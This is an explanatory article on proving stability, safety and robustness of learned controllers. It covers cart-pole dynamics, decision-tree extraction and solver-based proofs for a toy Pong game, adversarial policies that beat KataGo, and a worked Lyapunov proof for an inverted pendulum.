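# Provable stability, safety and robustness guarantees for learned control policies

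## What can be proved about a learned controller?

A controller is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote such rules by hand from the equations of the machine. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the rule until the reward is high. Researchers in that field call the rule a policy. It is often a neural network, a function with so many adjustable numbers that an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about what the machine will do in a state nobody has tried.

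Formally verifying a learned policy means trying to prove mathematically how it will behave, for example that a walking robot will not fall over when it starts from any posture in a given range. Such proofs exist, but each holds only under stated conditions, and these vary so much between proofs that calling a policy "verified" without stating them tells readers little.

### The cart-pole task

Much of the research uses one small test problem. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller must push the cart left or right so that the pole stays upright. Four numbers make up the state: the cart's position x and velocity v, the pole's angle θ from vertical (positive when it leans right) and its angular velocity ω. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, gave the equations of motion for a push of F newtons. The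 pole's angular acceleration α is

α = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l ω² sin θ) / M] / [l · (4/3 − m cos² θ / M)]

and the cart's acceleration is

dv/dt = [F + m l (ω² sin θ − α cos θ)] / M

Here g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²), m the mass of the pole (0.1 kg), M the mass of cart and pole together (1.1 kg) and l the distance from the hinge to the pole's centre of mass (0.5 m). The simulation advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, and at each step every variable changes by 0.02 times its current rate of change. A run fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track. The controller can only push with 10 newtons to the left or 10 newtons to the right, because Anderson did not permit a force of zero.

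If the pole starts upright with everything at rest, a push to the right gives it an angular acceleration of α ≈ −14.6 radians per second squared, so after one step it is tipping left at about 17 degrees per second. If the pushes to the right continue, the pole passes the 12-degree limit on the ninth step, less than a fifth of a second after the start.

Equations like these are a dynamics model: a function f that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Put a policy π in charge of the actions and the two form a closed loop,

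sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)),

in which the policy's output changes the state and the new state becomes the policy's next input.

Anderson's learning program received the state and, when a run failed, a signal of −1, but it had no access to the equations. One small network produced the probability of pushing right. Another learned to predict failure, and its predictions were used to reinforce actions that made failure look more distant and discourage those that made it look closer. Pushing at random kept the pole up for about 12 steps. Over ten training sessions of 500,000 steps each, the two-layer version of the program dropped the pole about 8,000 times per session and ended up balancing it for 120,000 steps at a stretch, on average. Training still works by trial and error with a score, although methods have changed a great deal since 1987.

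### What a high score shows

The version of the task commonly used today comes with the software library Gymnasium. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, each run starts from a random state with all four variables between −0.05 and 0.05, earns one point per step, and ends after 500 steps unless it fails sooner. The pass mark is an average of 475, so a controller can pass even if it drops the pole almost immediately in one run out of twenty, as long as it completes the other nineteen.

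A perfect average is better evidence, but it covers only the sampled runs. The starting box contains infinitely many states, and if the policy fails from one millionth of the box, a hundred test runs will almost certainly miss the failures. Statistics can bound how often failures occur, but such a bound doesn't prove that there are none. A proof covers all the states by treating them as a set.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a decision tree policy to play a toy version of the video game Pong. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that leads to an action. The tree played perfectly in every test, but a solver then found a starting state, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle could miss.

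König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked cart-pole trees with near-maximal scores and could not verify any of them as safe for 200 steps. For one tree, they could prove safety for only 27 steps. This does not mean that the pole falls at step 28, because their method is conservative and can raise false alarms. Some of the trees may therefore be safer than their proofs show. Still, the result shows that a high score can come with little provable safety, even on a task where the score only counts steps survived.

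### The common form of a guarantee

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, used one template to describe the aim of the techniques they surveyed for verifying learned policies: to prove that, for all initial states in some set, the controller, operating in some environment, produces trajectories that satisfy a specification. It helps to spell out the environment and the time span as well:

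for every starting state s₀ in S₀, every dynamics f in F, and every time t up to T, property P holds.

This leaves four slots to fill, and a guarantee can be strong in one and feeble in another.

A guarantee is stronger when it covers a larger set of starting states, S₀. If S₀ contains a single state and the model is deterministic, the proof amounts to one simulation run. In the MountainCarContinuous task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. König and colleagues tried to repair policies so that the car provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position the task allows, and succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts. They report that earlier proofs on this task covered only 15 to 30 percent of the starting positions.

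The strength of a guarantee depends on which times it covers. Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree for cart-pole keeps the pole up for ten steps from every state in the box of ±0.05, the same box that Gymnasium uses. At the standard step length, ten steps last 0.2 seconds. Even a policy that only pushes right takes nine steps to drop the pole from rest, so a ten-step guarantee on the standard task would rule out little besides very bad policies. A guarantee may also cover only the instants when the controller acts. *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) describes quadrotor flights that are inside their safety corridor at each of those instants but briefly leave it in between, which a proof over discrete steps misses.

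The same cart-pole proof also had a weakness in its dynamics. Bastani and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate as long as the pole stays close to vertical. F therefore contained only one function, which did not exactly match the simulator, let alone a physical cart. Any difference between the model in a proof and the system on which the policy runs is called model mismatch. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists it among the field's open problems, because most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and neither assumption holds for long in real systems.

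That leaves the property, which is where most of the confusion in terminology arises.

### Stability, safety and two kinds of robustness

Asymptotic stability means that trajectories starting near the goal state stay near it and converge to it. For cart-pole, the goal is usually the pole upright and the cart at rest in the middle, with all four state variables at zero. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory.

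Safety means that the closed loop never enters a stated set of bad states, such as those with the pole past 12 degrees. It does not require the system to converge. For example, Bastani and colleagues proved that a policy trained to drive the cart to the right while balancing the pole was safe for ten steps. That policy could not have been stable, because the cart never comes to rest.

They then trained another policy without the rightward motion and tried to prove it stable. It also had a perfect score of 200, but neither the tree nor the neural network behind it was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so training had not pushed the policy towards convergence.

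No policy for the standard task is asymptotically stable, however good it is at keeping the pole up. The force is always exactly ±10 newtons, so near the goal the pole's angular velocity changes by about 0.29 radians per second at every step. For a trajectory to converge, those changes would have to shrink to zero, which requires a controller whose force can also shrink to zero. At best, a policy for the standard task keeps the pole jittering around the vertical forever.

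A closed loop can also be stable but unsafe. For example, it might converge to the goal after sending the cart three metres along a track that ends at 2.4 metres.

Pointwise robustness is a property of the policy alone. A policy is robust at a state s, to within ε, if it outputs the same action at every state whose variables each differ from those of s by at most ε. The slides of Schilling and colleagues contain a cart-pole tree small enough to check by eye:

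- If θ ≤ −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

At the goal state, where every variable is zero, the tree pushes right. The nearest state with a different output has θ = −0.014, so at the goal the tree is robust to any error smaller than 0.014, or about 0.8 degrees for the angle. With θ at 0.1 radians and ω at zero, the margin grows to 0.114. This kind of robustness is attractive because researchers can check it without a model of the system's motion. By itself, though, it is little evidence of good control, because the policy "always push right" is robust at every state to errors of any size but drops the pole in nine steps.

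Control engineers, however, generally use "robustness" to mean that stability or safety still holds when the dynamics differ from the model. If the pole's centre of mass is 1 metre from the hinge instead of half a metre, the same push from rest gives the pole half the angular acceleration, 7.3 radians per second squared instead of 14.6. A safety proof for the short pole does not cover the long one, even if the policy outputs the same action in every state. A proof covers both poles only if F contains the dynamics of both. Pointwise robustness concerns errors in the policy's input, while robustness to model error concerns errors in f, and a policy can have either without the other.

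### One decision and a whole trajectory

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether they check a single decision or many in a row. Their example of a single-step property is that when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, its policy must not output "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise limits. To check this, a verifier needs only the policy and the set of readings. A multi-step property concerns the closed loop, for instance that no trajectory from a given starting set ever ends in a collision, so the verifier also needs the dynamics. Single-step guarantees do not imply multi-step ones because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

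The two-test tree above shows why the longer question is harder. The line θ = −0.014 cuts Gymnasium's starting box in two, and 36 percent of the states are pushed left and the rest right. One step later the groups have separated, one with angular velocities of roughly 0.23 to 0.34 radians per second and the other with roughly −0.35 to −0.23. The tree's thresholds then cut through the resulting sets again at every step, and a verifier has to keep track of all the pieces.

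Verifying a closed loop is harder in principle than verifying a single pass through the network. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, compare the two cases for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. The problem is to decide whether any input in one region leads to an output in another, with linear constraints bounding both regions. For a single pass, this is NP-complete. An algorithm can always answer it, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For the closed loop with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases.

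The proof makes the closed loop simulate a two-counter machine, a simple kind of program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The system's state consists of the current line number and the values of the two counters. The network computes what these three numbers will be after the next instruction, and the dynamics make its output the new state. The loop then reaches the line marked STOP exactly when the program halts, and mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide whether that happens for every program. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough.

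Schilling and colleagues proved that the problem is also undecidable for decision-tree controllers in unbounded time, even with very simple dynamics. With a finite horizon it is PSPACE-complete, so it is decidable and at least as hard as any problem in NP.

The theorems mean that no general procedure can decide every case, but a particular policy may still have a proof that covers all future time. A Lyapunov function can give such a proof in a finite argument, and so can an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

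### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

A verifier is a program that proves a property for all states in a set, finds a counterexample, or gives up. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer. The undecidability results mean that no verifier for closed loops over unbounded time can be both sound and complete in every case, and it is more sensible to sacrifice completeness than soundness.

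A counterexample is a concrete state, or a trajectory from one, that violates the property. A single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. Falsification is the search for counterexamples without covering every state. It takes less computation than proof and works on larger systems, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that the property holds.

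The false alarms mentioned earlier come from over-approximation. Exact sets of reachable states quickly get too complicated to store, so a verifier encloses them in simpler shapes. For example, a single box drawn around both groups of cart-pole states after the first step includes states with zero angular velocity, although no trajectory has an angular velocity anywhere near zero at that moment. If the enlarged set contains no bad states, neither does the true set, so the proof is valid. If the enlarged set does contain a bad state, a real trajectory may reach that state, or the over-approximation may have added it. For this reason, a "safe" verdict from König and colleagues' method is always a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong. Tighter shapes or smaller pieces reduce the over-approximation but require more computation.

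A verifier may be unsound because of bugs in its software. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs with 26 neural networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. Its developers trained each network to be wrong at the planted points and robust almost everywhere else, so that the usual attacks would miss the flaws and a verifier would have to attempt a proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the yearly contest included a benchmark of the same name. Every property in that benchmark is false, so a verifier that claims to prove one probably has a bug.

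Even a bug-free verifier can prove a property that the deployed controller lacks. The usual theory assumes that the network is evaluated with exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds at each operation, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the hardware and software they run on and change their output accordingly. With these networks, they misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but the result shows that model mismatch can come from the controller's own computer as well as from errors in physical quantities such as the mass of the pole.

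## How was a Pong-playing policy proved never to lose?

Bastani and colleagues first trained a neural network to play well, without trying to prove anything about it. They then copied the network's behaviour into a decision tree and proved properties of the tree.

A decision tree works well with a solver because the tree divides the state space into regions with flat sides and assigns one action to each. But trees are difficult to train directly by trial and error. On cart-pole, fitted Q iteration, an older method that trains trees this way, scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs.

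### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to copy a policy is to record the network's games and fit a tree to the recorded pairs of state and action. But those recordings contain only the states that a good player gets into. Sooner or later the tree makes a mistake that the network would not have made, and then has to act in a state unlike any in its training data. An earlier algorithm called DAGGER deals with this by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in each state the tree reached. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, adds weights to that scheme. Each round has four steps:

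1. The latest tree plays a number of games. In the first round, the network plays them.
2. The network labels every state from those games with the action it would take there, and the labelled states join the data from earlier rounds.
3. VIPER draws a training sample from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. A standard tree-fitting program, CART, fits a new tree to the sample.

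After the last round, VIPER returns whichever tree performed best. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a.

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the total expected from following the network from state s onwards. Suppose a game gives one point per step and the ball is about to land just to the right of the paddle. If moving right leads to 200 more points and moving left leads to 2, the state has a weight of 198. While the ball is moving up, all three actions may lead to about 200 points, so the weight is close to zero. CART therefore uses most of the tree's splits on states where a mistake can lose the game.

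Some training methods produce no Q-function, only a probability for each action. VIPER then uses the logarithm of that probability as Q, so a state gets a large weight if the network gives at least one action there a probability near zero.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that counting how often a policy departs from the network's moves is a poor way to judge it. In a small version, the corridor has nine squares on either side of the start. Stepping down at the left end scores 30 points, reaching the right end scores 29.5, and any impossible move ends the run with 0. The network moves left nine times and then steps down. A policy that always goes left matches nine of those ten moves but scores 0 because its tenth move is impossible, while a policy that always goes right scores 29.5 despite disagreeing with the network on almost every move.

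VIPER's weights only partly solve this problem, because they depend on how bad the worst possible action would be, not the action the tree would take. They would not help at all in the corridor, where every square has some move that forfeits everything and so gets the same weight. Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound on how much worse a copy can perform than the network, but the bound assumes a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so the case for the weights is mainly empirical.

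The evidence comes from Atari Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost and 21 is perfect. The table lists the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions, and one with 7,967 nodes has 3,983. Some tasks need larger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network it was extracted from (4,014 against 4,189).

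The solver examines the finished tree and does not use the network, so a poor copy cannot make the proof invalid. If VIPER copies the network badly, the proof attempt fails.

### Turning a game into inequalities

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree wins. They instead wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom.

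The state consists of the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vx, vy) and the position xp of the paddle's centre. At each step the policy moves the paddle left or right, or leaves it where it is. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. The ball moves at most 2 units per step in each direction, and its vertical speed is at least 1. The paddle extends L = 4 units to either side of its centre, so the player loses if the ball reaches y = 0 when x is 4 or more units from xp.

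A game can go on forever, but a solver can only examine a limited number of steps. Bastani and colleagues got round this by proving a statement about one stretch of play that applies again at the end of the stretch:

if the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be there again within 40 steps.

If this holds for every state in the upper half, it also holds for the state in which the ball returns, and so on indefinitely. A ball that gets past the paddle ends the game and never returns, so no ball can get past. A property that carries over from one state to the next in this way is called an inductive invariant. The figure of 40 is the time the slowest ball needs to fall the full height of the screen and climb back (2 × 20 / 1).

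The upper half and all the states that the closed loop passes through before each return to it together form an invariant set. The upper half alone is not invariant, because the ball leaves it on every descent.

Bastani and colleagues simplified the task further. A rising ball reaches the upper half without help from the paddle, so the solver only has to show that every ball that starts out falling in the upper half is rising again within 40 steps.

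To put this to a solver, they divided the state space into pieces S₁ to Sₖ. Within one piece, the tree always gives the same action and the ball either flies freely or bounces off the same surface. The next state is then a linear function of the current one. In free flight, for example, x becomes x + vx and y becomes y + vy, while at a side wall vx changes sign. One step of the game becomes the formula

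φₜ = (sₜ₋₁ in S₁ and sₜ = f₁(sₜ₋₁)) or … or (sₜ₋₁ in Sₖ and sₜ = fₖ(sₜ₋₁)).

The formula printed in 2018 has "if … then" where each "and" should be. Read literally, it doesn't restrict the ball's motion, so a solver would find a counterexample for any policy. Since the proof eventually succeeded, the error must be in the text and not in the program.

Bastani and colleagues gave the formulas to Z3, a program that decides whether any real numbers satisfy a given combination of linear inequalities. They used it to search for a counterexample, a run that starts in the upper half, satisfies φ₁ to φ₄₀ and never comes back. The search has 205 unknowns, because it uses 41 copies of the five state variables. A solution would describe a losing game step by step, and if Z3 shows that none exists, the policy never loses.

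A tree with 16 possible outcomes per step allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences of outcomes over 40 steps. When Z3 finds that a few conditions contradict each other, it discards every sequence that contains them, so it doesn't have to check the sequences one at a time.

### A losing start and two repairs

The network for the toy game scored the maximum of 250, one point per step, in each of 50 test games. VIPER turned it into a decision tree of 31 nodes, which also played perfectly. At the permitted speeds, 250 steps allow roughly six to twelve returns of the ball.

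Z3 then found the losing start mentioned earlier. When the ball is close to the screen's edge, the tree keeps switching the paddle back and forth, so it can fail to reach the ball in time. The network did not lose from the same start, but Bastani and colleagues say they could not tell whether it had other losing starts. VIPER may have introduced the flaw when it copied the network, but they could search exhaustively for flaws only in the tree.

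They examined the losing game by hand and found two ways to prevent it. The tree was taking a clearly poor action in one region of the state space, so the first fix was to add a question at the top of the tree that detects those states and gives a safer action. The second was to keep the tree unchanged and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, which raised L from 4 to 4.5. After either change, Z3 proved that no losing start remained. Every check took less than five seconds.

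Lengthening the paddle changes the game to suit the policy. With the original paddle, the tree had to be changed instead. An engineer can sometimes alter a machine to suit its policy, by fitting a stronger motor or a wider gripper, but the proof then applies to the altered machine.

Rerunning Z3 was as important as the repairs, because a change that fixes one region can break another. Bastani and colleagues diagnosed the problem themselves and left automatic repair to future work.

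### What "never loses" covers

The guarantee holds for unlimited time and for every horizontal position and velocity of the ball that the game allows. Taken literally, the starting set also includes every paddle position. If the ball starts at the left edge, halfway up and falling straight down at full speed, while the paddle is centred on the right edge, the paddle has to travel more than 26 units in the five steps before the ball lands. Bastani and colleagues do not state the paddle's speed, but for the proof to cover this start, the paddle must move more than 5 units per step, over twice the ball's maximum speed in either direction.

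The proof also depends on the toy game's physics, which has no friction and perfectly elastic bounces, so the ball's vertical speed stays constant. If the ball lost a little energy at each bounce, it would eventually slow below the minimum speed of 1, and the 40-step limit would no longer apply. The tree also receives the exact values of all five state variables. With a camera, an error of half a unit in the ball's measured position could send the paddle the wrong way, and the proof does not cover such errors.

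Replacing the opponent with a wall simplifies the proof the most, because the starting state then determines the ball's entire path as long as the paddle returns the ball. A proof for ordinary Pong would have to cover every starting state and everything the opponent might do from then on. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the extraction method to several agents at once, but showing that a set of trees plays well together does not prove that they would never lose to another opponent.

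### Checkers

Checkers has a proof that holds against all opponents. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Their program, Chinook, can be held to a draw but never beaten, according to *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007).

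The logic resembles that of the Pong proof. From every position in which it is Chinook's turn and it can still avoid losing, Chinook has at least one move after which every reply by the opponent either ends the game without a loss for Chinook or leads to another such position. The team did not have to examine every position, because the proof needs only one good move for Chinook in each position, though it must cover all the opponent's replies. According to the University of Alberta, the team had to solve 19 of the three-move openings to settle the result from the normal starting position.

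Checkers also has an advantage over any physical task because the rules of the game are its dynamics, so there is no model mismatch. The Pong proof took seconds, while the checkers proof took 18 years, but the Pong proof is exact only for a game that its authors invented.

### Go programs and the opponents that beat them

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for a proof like the one for checkers. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. Researchers had some reason to hope that this would make them hard to exploit, because idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

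Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

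Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, which blocked this attack, and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training the new adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72 percent of games when KataGo's search made ten million visits per move.

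The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, whereas KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he began with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

KataGo and the Pong tree were both trained and tested on states that came up in normal play, and both failed in states that did not. Z3 could search all of the remaining states in Pong, but in Go researchers are limited to falsification, in which they train an adversary to look for failures.

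### Attempts to defend KataGo

In Go, there is no solver to rerun after a repair, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developers had already tried one of these defences. From December 2022, they started a small share of training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that contained the ring attack. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the convolutional design had caused KataGo to overlook large rings, the transformer should have fixed the problem.

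| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
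| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough to make KataGo superhuman, so all of these losses occurred at superhuman strength. The new attacks were all variations on the ring except the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against almost every time. The separately trained adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computing power. In their arms race, it took 18 times as much as the defence.

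Later results on network design look better but come from an easier test. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They played 30 games against Wang and colleagues' original adversary from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70 percent of games against a purely convolutional network and in 24 percent against the mixed one. This is a clear improvement, but the adversary had not trained against the new network. KataGo trained on ring positions also beat the original adversary, but no longer did once Tseng and colleagues let the adversary adapt.

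Other researchers are changing self-play itself. *GARIP* (2026) describes a training method that uses a running average as a moving reference point, to stop an agent from cycling between strategies that each beat the last. The agents faced newly trained opponents, a demanding test, in Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex. The method made agents harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles, but not in a game without such cycling. The experiments did not include Go.

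KataGo's main training run switched in August 2026 to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient according to its update log. There is nothing in the log about the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to that attack too, so the new design alone is not a reason to think the weakness has gone.

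## What does it take to prove that a cart-pole policy is stable?

Cart-pole has known equations of motion, so a proof can cover everything a controller will ever do, whereas in Go researchers can only search for failures. The Pong proof covered unlimited time by finding a situation that keeps recurring. A stable controller must instead bring the system ever closer to one state, and the standard way to prove this is to find a quantity that keeps decreasing until the system reaches that state.

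### Lyapunov's theorem

For a pendulum hanging from a hinge, this quantity is its mechanical energy. Friction drains the energy at a rate of bω², where b is the friction coefficient and ω the angular velocity. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) uses this to show that the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom, where its energy is lowest, even though its path has no convenient formula.

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov extended the argument to any function that behaves like energy. Put the goal at s = 0 and let f describe the closed loop, with the policy included. A Lyapunov function V has to meet two conditions:

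- V(0) = 0, and V(s) > 0 at every other state.
- V falls along every trajectory. In continuous time, where ds/dt = f(s), this means ∇V(s) · f(s) < 0 for every s other than 0. In discrete time, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ), it means V(f(s)) < V(s).

The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate of change of V along the trajectory. You can compute it without solving the equations of motion.

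Engineers usually check these conditions only in a limited region, such as a box around the goal. The proof then covers any sublevel set that lies entirely inside that region. A sublevel set is the set of all states where V is at most some number ρ. A trajectory can't leave such a set because V would have to rise, and V falls everywhere inside the checked region. The proof doesn't cover every start in the box, because a trajectory that starts outside the sublevel set can leave the box while V is still falling and enter unchecked states.

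Call this set G, and assume that it is bounded. The proof of convergence takes four steps:

1. A trajectory that starts in G stays in G.
2. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c.
3. Suppose c is greater than zero. The trajectory then stays forever among states where V is between c and ρ. These states form a closed, bounded set that excludes the goal, so the rate at which V falls has a smallest value γ > 0 there. V would drop by at least γ every second and eventually become negative, which is impossible.
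4. V therefore approaches zero. The goal is the only state in G where V is zero, so the state approaches the goal.

Asymptotic stability also requires trajectories that start near the goal to stay near it. They do, because every ball around the goal, however small, contains a sublevel set.

The argument is the same in discrete time, with "every step" in place of "every second", except that the state can now jump from one step to the next. In *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) consider the part of a ball around the goal where V is low, and argue that trajectories stay there because V never rises. Their proof doesn't address the possibility that a trajectory jumps out of the ball to a distant state where V is also low. The theorem is still correct, because f is continuous, so states close enough to the goal can only move to other states close to it.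 For a larger region, the proof has to rule out such jumps.

A proof in continuous time also may not hold for a controller that acts in discrete steps. With ds/dt = −s, the function V = s² falls for any nonzero s. But if a computer advances the same equation in steps of length 3, each step turns s into −2s and V quadruples. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, point out that learned controllers often need noticeable time to compute an action, so the discrete-time conditions are the relevant ones.

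### A proof by hand

An inverted pendulum has only two state variables, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω, so it is possible to write out a complete proof. The mass is m = 0.15 kg, the length l = 0.5 m, the friction coefficient b = 0.1 and g = 9.81 m/s². A motor at the hinge applies a torque u:

ml² · dω/dt = mgl sin θ − bω + u.

The controller is u = −1.2θ − 0.1ω, so it pushes against both the tilt and the motion. Dividing by ml² = 0.0375 gives

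dω/dt = 19.62 sin θ − 32θ − 5.333ω.

Mechanical energy is no use as a Lyapunov function here, because it is highest at the top. But the term −1.2θ acts like a spring that pulls the pendulum upright, and the combined energy of pendulum and spring, divided by ml², is ω²/2 + 16θ² − 19.62(1 − cos θ). This is lowest at the goal. It changes at a rate of −5.333ω², which is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, even if it is tilted. Two extra terms fix that:

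V = ω²/2 + 16θ² − 19.62(1 − cos θ) + θω + 2.667θ².

V is positive away from the goal. Because 1 − cos θ is at most θ²/2, V is at least ω²/2 + θω + 8.857θ². This lower bound equals (ω + θ)²/2 + 8.357θ², which is zero only at the goal.

Next, differentiate V, using dθ/dt = ω:

dV/dt = ω · dω/dt + 32θω − 19.62ω sin θ + ω² + θ · dω/dt + 5.333θω.

After substituting the equation for dω/dt, every term that contains both θ and ω cancels:

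dV/dt = −4.333ω² − 32θ² + 19.62θ sin θ.

Since θ sin θ is never more than θ²,

dV/dt ≤ −4.333ω² − 12.38θ².

This is negative everywhere except at the goal. The inequality holds for all θ and ω, and every sublevel set of V is bounded, so the pendulum converges to the goal from every starting state. The same bound shows that V falls at a rate of at least 0.6V per second, so it halves at least every 1.2 seconds.

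### How a torque limit shrinks the region

The proof assumes that the motor can deliver whatever torque the controller commands. When the pendulum hangs straight down, the controller commands 3.77 newton-metres, about five times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum (mgl = 0.736 newton-metres). A real motor has a maximum torque, and the equation for dω/dt is no longer correct when the controller commands more than that.

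If the torque limit is ū, the calculation holds only where 1.2θ + 0.1ω is between −ū and ū, a strip through the goal. The proof does not cover the whole strip, because the pendulum can leave it even while V is falling. With a limit of 0.75, for example, the state θ = 0.2, ω = 5 is inside the strip, since the controller computes a torque of 0.74. But the pendulum is moving so fast that the computed torque passes 0.75 within four milliseconds.

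The certified region is therefore a sublevel set of V that fits inside the strip. On the strip's edges, the lower bound ω²/2 + θω + 8.857θ² on V is at least 6.07ū², so every state where V is below 6.07ū² lies inside the strip. The table applies this to three torque limits from the literature.

| Torque limit | Certified region | Largest certified angle when starting at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 N·m (8.15 mgl) | V below 218 | 212° |
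| 0.75 N·m (1.02 mgl) | V below 3.4 | 35° |
| 0.245 N·m (mgl/3) | V below 0.36 | 12° |

With the strongest motor, the certificate still covers a pendulum that starts out hanging straight down. With the weakest, it covers only small tilts.

A smaller certified region does not always mean a smaller region of attraction. At 0.75 newton-metres, the motor can just overcome gravity at any angle, and a different function proves convergence from every state. Let c(z) be z cut off at ±0.75, and let

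W = ml²ω²/2 + ∫ [c(1.2φ) − mgl sin φ] dφ, integrated from 0 to θ.

W is positive away from the goal and grows without limit with distance from it. Its rate of change is at most −bω², so W can stay constant only while ω is zero, and the goal is the only state where the pendulum can remain at rest. LaSalle's invariance principle, an extension of Lyapunov's theorem, then implies that the pendulum converges to the goal. The 35-degree limit therefore comes from the choice of V, not from the controller.

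When the motor's torque is limited to 0.245 newton-metres, the region of attraction itself shrinks. If the pendulum starts at rest more than 19.5 degrees from upright, gravity is stronger than the motor and the pendulum falls. It comes to rest about 160 degrees from upright, with the motor still applying its maximum torque.

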